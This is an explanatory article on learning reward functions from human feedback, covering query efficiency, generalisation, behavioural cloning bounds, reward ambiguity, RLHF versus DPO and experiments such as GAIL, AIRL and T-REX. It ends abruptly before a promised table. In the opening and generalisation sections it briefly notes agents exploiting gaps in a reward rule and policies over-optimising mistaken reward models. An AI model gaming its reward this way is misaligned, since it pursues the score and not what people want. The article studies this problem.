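# Query efficiency and generalisation in learning reward functions from human feedback

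## What is learned, what people are asked, and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number. This is much harder for tidying a kitchen or answering a medical question than for a game of Go, and an agent may exploit whatever the rule leaves out. In reward learning, people instead compare, rate, correct or demonstrate behaviour, a program fits a reward function to the resulting data, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the fitted function. The approach has become a standard stage in training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

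Human judgement is the scarce input, so much of the research concerns how few answers a method needs (its query efficiency) and whether what it learns still holds in situations nobody judged (its generalisation). Each term covers several quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### A robot, a goal and a trap

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used a simple task that can serve as a running example. A robot moves in a unit square that contains a goal region and a trap region. Its state is its position and its action is a velocity. In training it starts in the corner at (0, 0), near the goal. In the test it starts in the opposite corner, close to the trap, which it has to go around to reach the goal. The robot doesn't know where either region is, but a user does and can judge any single step as good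 (it ends in the goal), unsafe (it ends in the trap) or neutral.

The standard vocabulary, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in full, fits this task directly. The environment consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A reward function R(s, a) scores taking action a in state s. Suppose it gives +1 for a step into the goal, −1 for a step into the trap and 0 otherwise. A policy π is the rule by which the robot picks a velocity at each position. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

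$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here H is the number of steps and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If only the last two steps of a five-step run end in the goal, the return is 2 without discounting (γ = 1) and about 1.39 with γ = 0.9. The expected return J(π) is the average return over the runs that policy π produces.

The same terms apply to language models in a simpler form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the prompt as the starting state and the entire response as one action. The response normally does not determine the next prompt, so a trajectory has a single step, and the reward model scores the response as a whole. Training starts from a pretrained model instead of random behaviour and usually includes a penalty for moving far from that model.

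### Three methods side by side

| | Behavioural cloning | Reward learning with passive queries | Active reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Demonstrations: states paired with the person's actions | Labels on queries that are fixed in advance or random; an environment or simulator | A source of candidate queries, a person or oracle who answers on request, and a rule for ranking queries; an environment or simulator |
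| What it fits | A mapping from states to actions | A reward model, then a policy | A reward model, refitted as labels arrive, and a policy |
| Output | A policy | A reward model and a policy | A reward model and a policy |

In behavioural cloning, a person steers the robot to the goal several times, and a network learns to predict velocity from position. The network does not explicitly represent the goal. It has no examples to copy away from the demonstrated paths, and small errors can compound. Supervised fine-tuning also trains language models to imitate examples, token by token. RLHF, as Lambert describes it, trains the model at the level of whole responses and also teaches it which responses to avoid.

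Passive reward learning often works offline. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes training a reward model on a static set of labelled trajectories, then using the learned reward to train an agent. For the robot, the labelled steps might come from random runs that begin at (0, 0), and few such runs get near the trap. An active learner ranks candidate queries by an acquisition function, such as how strongly several reward models disagree about them, so it could query the far corner.

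Active and passive reward learning produce the same outputs, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the choice of questions. Comparing either with behavioural cloning changes three things at once: the kind of help people give, the object the program fits, and whether the agent needs to practise in an environment. Direct alignment algorithms, such as Direct Preference Optimization, learn from pairwise comparisons but, as Lambert notes, optimise the policy without an intermediate reward model.

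### What people are asked

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define six kinds of feedback and give a training loss for each. In a demonstration, the person performs a run, which is assumed to be optimal by their own standards. In a pairwise comparison, the person judges which of two segments (short stretches of trajectory) is better, or declares a tie. In a scalar rating, the person rates one segment, from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments. In a correction, the person improves an imperfect segment, for example by rerouting the robot's path around the trap. In the other two kinds, descriptions and descriptive preferences, the person judges groups of similar states and actions instead of particular runs.

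All of these can train a reward model. For ratings, Metz and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the rating and the sum of predicted rewards over the segment. They convert corrections and demonstrations into comparisons, in which the corrected segment beats the original and the demonstration beats a run of random behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single formula for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, known as reward-rational choice. The person picks an option c from a set, each option corresponds to a trajectory ψ(c), and

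$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. An emergency stop fits this model of choice because the person chooses between letting the robot continue and having it stand still.

The kinds of feedback fit a common formula but are not interchangeable. Kaufmann and colleagues describe comparisons as easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but each comparison carries little information. Ratings have no built-in reference point, so the person has to keep them consistent. Demonstrations carry more information but require somebody who can do the task, and people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Metz and colleagues simulated all six kinds of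 feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 segments or descriptive clusters per dataset. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, though demonstrations did better in one swimming task. The simulated feedback came from known reward functions, so the ranking reflects how informative the labels were and not how hard people would find them to give.

### Querying, fitting and training

The basic loop in its modern form comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and has three processes:

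1. The current policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program selects pairs of segments from these runs and sends them to a person for comparison.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run at the same time. The loop repeats because, as the policy improves, the robot reaches positions that no earlier query covered.

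Fitting requires an assumption about how a person's choice depends on reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let r₁ and r₂ be the total predicted rewards of segments σ₁ and σ₂. Then the probability that the person prefers σ₁ is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose one clip shows the robot spending two steps in the goal, for a total of 2, and another shows it spending one step there, for a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Under the model, the person would therefore choose the worse clip about 27 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

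The reward model's parameters are those that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set D of labelled pairs:

$$L=-\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)\in D}\big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1)\big]$$

The label μ is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, if the person chooses the better clip, the loss increases by 0.31 and training widens the reward gap; if they choose the worse clip, the loss increases by 1.31 and training narrows the gap.

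The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. A reward model's raw score has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescale predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. The 0.73 in the example then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and no predicted probability can exceed 0.95, which limits how much a single mistaken answer can distort the fit.

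### Labels, minutes, steps and compute

Authors use "sample efficiency" and "data efficiency" for savings in different things. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) count labels. Their algorithm for language models used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. They also give a 1,000-fold figure, but it is an extrapolation to a million labels. Even label counts use different units across studies. A query in Reddy and colleagues' robot task asks for a judgement on a single step, while a query in Christiano and colleagues' work asks for a comparison of two clips, each one to two seconds long.

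Methods can rank differently when feedback is measured in minutes of human time rather than number of labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took roughly 35 to 60 minutes; questions about whole trajectories would be fewer but slower. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) multiplies the number of queries of each type by their measured average time, because its sparse-label queries take less time than its preference queries. The preference-based methods were still considerably better after 20 minutes of feedback. The cost of feedback also depends on who gives it, since an expert's time costs more. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a label in medical assistance may need an expert.

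Environment steps measure how much the agent practises. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which an agent needed between about 100 and 1,000 queries but around a million steps. Steps cost little in simulation, but on a physical robot they may cost more than the labels, so a method that halves the queries by doubling the steps could cost more overall. Query counts can also leave out prior data. Some methods that need few queries start with human demonstrations, a reward model from similar tasks or a pretrained model of the environment; *UBP2* (2026) excludes all of these to test feedback efficiency from scratch.

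Learning a reward function also takes compute. The method of Reddy and colleagues trains several reward networks and solves an optimisation problem for each trajectory it presents for judgement. Using more machine time to save human effort is often sensible, but a plot of performance against labels does not show how much compute a method used.

### Scores and learning curves

Regret is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. It equals J* − J(π), where J* is the highest expected return of any policy and J(π) is the expected return of the learned policy. If the best policy for the robot earns 10 on average and the learned one earns 7, the regret is 3. Calculating it requires the true reward function, which is one reason researchers like simulated tasks. Theoretical papers also use the word for losses that accumulate during learning. *Efficient Preference-Based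 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates guarantees about this cumulative regret from guarantees that the final policy is near-optimal. A robot that falls into the trap fifty times during training and then finds the best route has high cumulative regret but no final regret.

Returns in different tasks have different scales, so authors often normalise them:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi)-J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}}-J_{\text{low}}}$$

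The low reference is commonly a random policy. Reddy and colleagues take their high reference from an agent whose reward model was trained on 100 expert and 100 random trajectories. The same formula works for success rates. If the random policy succeeded in 5% of runs, the high-reference agent in 95% and the learned policy in 68%, the score would be 0.70. A weaker high reference would raise the score even if the learned policy stayed the same.

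Open-ended language tasks rarely have a known true reward, so researchers usually measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. If ties count as half a win, a 50% win rate means the judge prefers each equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1 if the difference is the same on every prompt. A win rate depends on the baseline and the judge, so win rates against different baselines are not comparable.

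A learning curve plots any of these scores against the number of labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) formalises a point on the curve as the return of the policy learned from B labels chosen by a given strategy. Query efficiency is then the smallest B at which the curve reaches a stated level. The ten-fold gain of Asghari and colleagues is a horizontal distance between two curves, because it compares the number of labels needed for equal performance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a vertical distance, an improvement in performance of up to 30.8% over standard active preference learning in simulation when queries are few. This does not mean that the method needs 30.8% fewer questions.

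### Three meanings of generalisation

Generalisation in the narrowest sense means predicting unseen comparisons correctly. Researchers hold back some labelled pairs, fit the reward model to the rest, and check how often it predicts the held-back answers. The test takes little compute and needs no policy training. But if the held-back pairs come from the same runs as the training pairs, the test covers only familiar situations. A reward model for the robot could predict every comparison near (0, 0) correctly and still contain no information about the trap.

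To generalise to new environments or prompts, a reward model has to score states or responses unlike those in its training data, while the person's wishes stay the same. This change in situations is called distribution shift. Reddy and colleagues create it by moving the robot's starting point to the other corner. For a language model, the equivalent would be a new subject or type of request.

The remaining meaning concerns how a policy trained against the reward model behaves. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake, so the inputs are not a fixed test set. In the robot task, two baselines that drew their queries from real training runs produced reward models that wrongly scored moving up and to the right, past the goal, as good. A policy that optimises such a model moves in that direction. Over-optimisation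 means pushing the learned reward past the point where true performance starts to fall.

A policy can also be good without the learned reward function being highly accurate everywhere. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid and can make only four moves. Common active learning methods would ask for ratings of all the items about equally often, but the ratings of items the robot cannot reach don't affect where it should go.

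## When learning a reward should generalise better than copying behaviour

For the robot in the unit square, a reward function has to specify little more than the outlines of two regions, while a policy has to specify a velocity for every position. The right velocity depends on where both regions lie and how the robot moves. If the trap moves, the reward changes in one place, but the best route may change across half the square. If the wheels begin to slip, the reward stays the same, although the robot should now keep further from the trap.

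Ng and Russell built on this intuition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is about extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In 2004, Abbeel and Ng applied the idea as apprenticeship learning, learning the reward from demonstrations.

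The claim is about the true reward function, but a learner has only an estimate fitted to limited data. Whether that estimate generalises better than a copied policy depends on how copying fails and how much the learner can infer about the reward from the data.

### How a copying error grows

Errors compound in behavioural cloning because the policy trains on states the demonstrator visited but runs on states its own actions lead to, so one mistake makes the next more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the resulting regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

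Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a convenient form. A run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. On the states the demonstrator visits, the learned policy picks a different action with probability ε. If C(π) is the expected total cost of a run and π_E is the demonstrator's policy, then

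$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Roughly, the robot can make its first error at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and that error can spoil up to T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is therefore at most T²ε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of a 100-step run cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a policy that matches the demonstrator 99% of the time.

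Actual losses can be smaller than this and still be serious. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input but must use its own previous output at test time. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound.

Their remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an interactive form of imitation. The learner first clones some demonstrations. It then runs its own policy, the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

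$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon+O(1)$$

The last term does not grow with T. The number u bounds how much the total can rise if the policy takes one wrong action and the expert takes over from there. If the expert can recover from any wrong action while adding at most 2 to the total, then u = 2 and the main term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 100 for cloning. If a wrong action can drop the robot into a trap that it cannot leave, u can be as large as 100 and DAgger's advantage disappears. Using the same ε in both calculations favours DAgger somewhat, because its ε refers to the states the learner reaches, where matching the expert may be harder.

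DAgger's better bound comes from training on the learner's own states. DAgger doesn't learn a reward, so the bound alone is not an argument for learning one. Reward learning can obtain the same gain without an expert available during training, because the agent practises in the environment and the reward model scores what it does.

### When copying is enough

The quadratic bound motivated a whole line of interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the case against plain cloning is weaker than it looked. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrated action. Practitioners already use this loss widely, including for language models. Suppose there are n demonstrated runs, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner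 chooses from a finite set Π of policies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret relative to the demonstrator is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the run, T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, it is 8 × 17.5/1,000 = 0.14, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. The older analysis, which uses a loss that counts wrong actions, has an extra factor of T. At 100 steps, its bound is about 1.7 before constants, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

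The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Two policies that never disagree during a run earn the same reward, and if they disagree at all, the total loss is at most R. Regret is therefore at most R times the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the run. The log loss controls error over the whole run directly, while counting wrong actions controls only the average error per step, and extending that to the whole run adds a factor of T.

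The result requires that Π contains the demonstrator's policy, that the demonstrator is deterministic, and that the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as a single network does. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with T. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions no imitation algorithm, interactive or not, can improve on linear growth for every policy class.

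Human demonstrators may not meet these assumptions. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error may shrink only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows as T² when there is reward at every step. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε₀ of steps, the bound for action-counting cloning contains a term RTε₀ that further demonstrations do not reduce. This can happen when a person relies on something the robot's camera does not show. In Foster and colleagues' tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, regret did not increase significantly with the length of the run. However, the demonstrators were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, so the first assumption held by construction. Regret did increase with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require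 a more complex policy.

These guarantees also apply only to the environment where the demonstrations took place. Even a million demonstrations starting from (0, 0) do not bound the robot's regret when it starts beside the trap. Transfer to new situations is therefore the more promising part of Ng and Russell's claim.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A learned reward transfers to a new situation only if the data determine the parts of it that matter there. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

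The best-known example is potential shaping. Let s′ be the state that follows action a in state s, and let Φ assign a number to every state, with zero for states that end the run. The shaped reward is

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a complete run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Comparisons of complete runs from the same start therefore cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂. Comparisons of short clips sometimes can, because a clip's total also includes a term for its final state.

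Shaping still works after the dynamics change only if the reward model takes the next state as an input, but many models score only the state and the action. Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a goal on the right, and Φ is minus its distance from the goal. Without discounting, shaping adds 1 for each step to the right and subtracts 1 for each step to the left. A model that takes only states and actions as inputs can represent this as a bonus for the command "right". If somebody reverses the wiring, so that "right" moves the robot left, the bonus still applies to that command and the optimised policy drives the robot away from the goal. The baselines in Reddy and colleagues' task that scored moving up and to the right as good made a similar error.

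Another ambiguity matters even when the model takes the next state as input. Skalse and colleagues define a transformation called S′-redistribution, which can change the reward in any way that preserves its expected value for each state and action under the training dynamics. It can therefore change the reward freely for steps that are impossible in training. For example, a robot might start in a room with an open corridor to the goal and a locked door to the trap. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal or the trap.

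| Step | In training | Reward A (true) | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | Possible | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor to goal | Possible | +1 | +1 |
| Start to trap | Impossible, door locked | −1 | +2 |

The two rewards agree on every run that can occur in training, so even unlimited demonstrations, ratings or comparisons of real runs would fit both equally well, and both lead to the same policy. If the door is then unlocked, with γ = 0.9, the best policy under reward A still takes the corridor and earns 0.9. The best policy under reward B goes through the door, which has a true reward of −1, so its regret is 1.9. A cloned policy would keep taking the corridor and have no regret.

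Under a different change, the reward model does better than the cloned policy. Suppose the corridor is blocked and the door now opens onto a second passage to the goal. A reward model that scores being at the goal, however the robot got there, lets the robot find the new route, while the cloned policy keeps walking towards the blockage. Whether a reward model learns to score the goal or the usual way of reaching it depends on its inputs and the variety of its training data. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work that found less ambiguity after combining behaviour from several tasks. In the locked-door example, a single question about an imagined step into the trap would rule out reward B, which is a reason to ask people about hypothetical behaviour.

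### What the comparisons have to cover

A reward can be identifiable in principle and still be poorly determined by the labels at hand. Coverage is the extent to which the data vary in the respects that decide which behaviour is best. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make this precise for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They take the difference in features between the two options in each compared pair and collect the average squares and products of these differences in a matrix Σ. The error bound is then multiplied by

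$$\Lambda=\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big\rVert_2$$

where λ is a small positive constant. Λ is large when the compared options hardly ever differ in some respect. Suppose the only feature is distance from the trap. If the mean squared difference is 0.25, Λ is about 2. If both clips in every pair stay equally far from the trap, the mean squared difference is 0, and with λ = 0.0001, Λ is 100. More labels of the same sort leave it at 100.

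Nika and colleagues use this setting to compare two-stage RLHF with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Both have an error term for the penalty on moving away from the starting policy. Leaving out that term, coverage and constants, the loss from having only n comparisons is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

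Here d_R is the number of reward features, d_P the number of policy features and β the strength of the penalty. DPO cannot use a β close to zero, and with its best β its loss is of order √(d_P/n). With 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, RLHF would therefore need about a hundredth as many labels as DPO for the same bound. This advantage disappears when the numbers of features are equal. Nika and colleagues expect the two numbers to be similar when each prompt gets a single response, and the reward to have fewer features than the policy in tasks where one action affects the next.

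RLHF loses its advantage to DPO when its reward model cannot represent the true reward well. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by up to ε_app, the RLHF error bound includes a 2ε_app term that more labels do not reduce. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as the data grow, if its policy class contains a good policy. These theorems cover linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalisation. Neural networks learn their own features, so d_R and d_P are only a rough guide for them.

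### Whether judging is easier than doing

For language models, developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and start it from the same weights, so parameter counts give no reason to expect that learning a reward will need less data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning a reward and then optimising it produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum at each stage. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the labels, and sampling more responses from the policy adds none.

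Learning a reward and then training a policy on it with reinforcement learning often works better in practice than training the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues favour the hypothesis that this happens because, for many tasks, judging a result is simpler than producing it. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that runs which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The first stage can therefore find a simple reward from limited labels, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

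The equivalence theorem does not rule out better generalisation from learning a reward, because converting a reward into its best policy requires solving a planning problem, which makes it harder than the reverse. The policy's probabilities already reflect how each choice affects the rest of the run, so a model that fits them directly must also learn the result of that planning from the labels.

The hypothesis requires that the reward be simpler than the policy and that the reward model need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The advantage should therefore disappear when judging a response is as complicated as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation with the Pythia language models, using DPO as the optimiser in both arms so that only the training data differed. With ordinary summaries, a further round of training on responses ranked by a reward model improved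 the directly trained policy. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, the improvement was at most about 1 percentage point. It also vanished when the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Predicting that score in effect requires the reference, and a model that had the reference could simply write the summary.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first could have other explanations. Very short summaries may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-4o both ranked the training pairs and judged the outcome. Limited room for improvement does not explain the ROUGE-L result, since another pass of direct training still raised the score slightly. In a separate check, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that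 the reward for this task is fairly simple.

The experiments compare two uses of preference labels, so they apply to behavioural cloning only by analogy. Swamy and colleagues trace the argument back to Ng and Russell, who implicitly assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. If Swamy and colleagues are right, learning a reward model reduces the number of labels needed when labels are scarce, but this advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the right action in every situation.

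### Somewhere to practise

A reward function can't guide an agent's behaviour until an optimiser turns it into a policy. Ge's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, shows that this step takes two inputs, the reward and a dynamics model, which describes how the environment moves from one state to the next. Without a dynamics model, the agent has to practise in the environment itself, whereas behavioural cloning needs neither the model nor the practice.

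This requirement is easier to meet in some fields than in others. For a language model, the dynamics within a response are known exactly, because each new token is added to the text so far. A robot needs a simulator or real practice, and real practice can include falling into the trap. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator may work only there, and over-optimisation remains a risk even in an accurate one.

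When the dynamics change, the old reward may still be right, but the old policy usually needs further training or planning under the new dynamics. If an experiment lets the reward learner practise in the test environment but runs the cloned policy there unchanged, it measures the combined benefit of the reward and the practice.

### Conditions that favour each method

| | Favours learning a reward | Favours behavioural cloning |
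|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will act | New starting points, layouts or dynamics, with labels that cover the outcomes that matter there | The environment in which the demonstrations took place |
| What people can provide | Reliable judgements, but poor or inconsistent demonstrations | Many consistent demonstrations that the policy class can reproduce |
| Shape of the task | A simple goal that takes many dependent steps to reach | Few steps, or a standard of quality as complicated as the behaviour itself |
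| Form of the reward model | Inputs that capture what people care about, including the next state where it matters | No adequate inputs or features for scoring outcomes |
| Practice | A good simulator or safe, cheap trials | No usable model, and trials that are dangerous or expensive |

The last row can outweigh the others. There is good reason to learn a reward for a delivery robot that will work in unfamiliar buildings, but if its builders have no adequate simulator and cannot let it practise, they cannot turn that reward into behaviour. If an expert can supervise a limited number of runs, the builders can use DAgger to train the robot on corrections for the states it actually reaches, without a reward model.

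## Experiments comparing reward learning with behavioural cloning

In most published experiments, reward learning outperforms behavioural cloning, often by a wide margin. But in most of these experiments the reward learner also trained for millions of steps in a simulator, and in several it used judgements that were not available to the cloned policy. A reported gain can therefore come from the learned reward, the simulator training or the additional judgements.

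### Few demonstrations and millions of steps

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) compared behavioural cloning with the method in the title (GAIL) on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy network to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies on each task's true reward. Each demonstrated run supplied about 50 state-action pairs, and both methods used the same policy network.

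The table shows their scores for four simulated walking and running bodies, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Body | Demonstrated runs | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
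| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 0.59 | 1.08 |

On Hopper, GAIL did better with four demonstrations than behavioural cloning did with 25. Cloning used no interaction with the environment, but GAIL used 25 million steps (75 million on Humanoid), which Ho and Ermon describe as comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true reward.

The cloning scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. On Walker, a two-legged body, cloning scored 0.89 with 11 demonstrations but only 0.24 with 25. More data should not lower the score that much, so luck in individual training runs is a likely explanation. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven trained policies on four of the simpler tasks, but on the larger bodies they averaged only over 50 runs of the trained policy. Cloning did best on one task, Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations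 it averaged −11.0, compared with −67.2 for GAIL and −43.2 for a random policy.

GAIL does not learn a reusable reward function. When training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert and outputs 0.5 for every input. Comparing GAIL with cloning therefore mainly measures how much trial and error helps when demonstrations are scarce. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes the choice this way, noting that GAIL does not need continual access to an expert, as DAgger does, but needs a great deal of trial and error.

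### Changed mazes and bodies

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a reward learned in one environment still works in another. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but builds the discriminator around a score with two parts:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of the score that depends on how the training environment works, leaving g as a reward that depends only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the environment's states are sufficiently connected, then g at the optimum equals the true reward up to a constant.

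In one of Fu and colleagues' two tests, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall was on the left in training and on the right in testing. In the other, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged "ant" after it had learned to run forwards. AIRL trained a new policy on its learned reward in each altered environment, while the GAIL policy was reused unchanged. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently in the changed maze. With the disabled ant, it produced a policy that crawled forwards on the hind legs. That policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for the transferred GAIL policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

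This is good evidence that the form of the reward matters, because versions of AIRL that scored state-action pairs had the same chance to retrain and failed in the changed maze. It is weaker evidence against copying, because the GAIL policy had no opportunity to adapt and Fu and colleagues did not include a behavioural cloning baseline. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well with 50 demonstrations, though restricting AIRL's reward to states lowered its score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

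Later work suggests that the transfer result is more fragile than it first looked. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL failed to relearn the task in one of the transfer settings, and the paper raises the possibility that the leg lengths in the original ant test had made relearning easier. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), success depended on which reinforcement learning algorithms were used to learn the reward and to retrain on it. Learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and retraining with soft actor-critic (SAC), which explores more, performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC gave poor results whichever algorithm was used for retraining. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers overlapping experiments,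 adds the missing baseline of a cloned policy moved directly into the new environment, though that policy still gets no training there.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator, so even a perfect copy of a poor demonstrator is a poor policy. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this limit to argue for learning rewards from ranked demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, draws short segments from pairs of demonstrations and fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as the preferred one. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximises the fitted reward.

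For the Atari video games, 12 partly trained agents each supplied one run as a demonstration. The cloning baseline was behavioural cloning from observation (BCO). Neither BCO nor T-REX was given the demonstrators' actions, which BCO infers from successive screens. In a further test, crowd workers compared videos of the runs, and T-REX was trained on their majority votes. The table shows five of the eight games.

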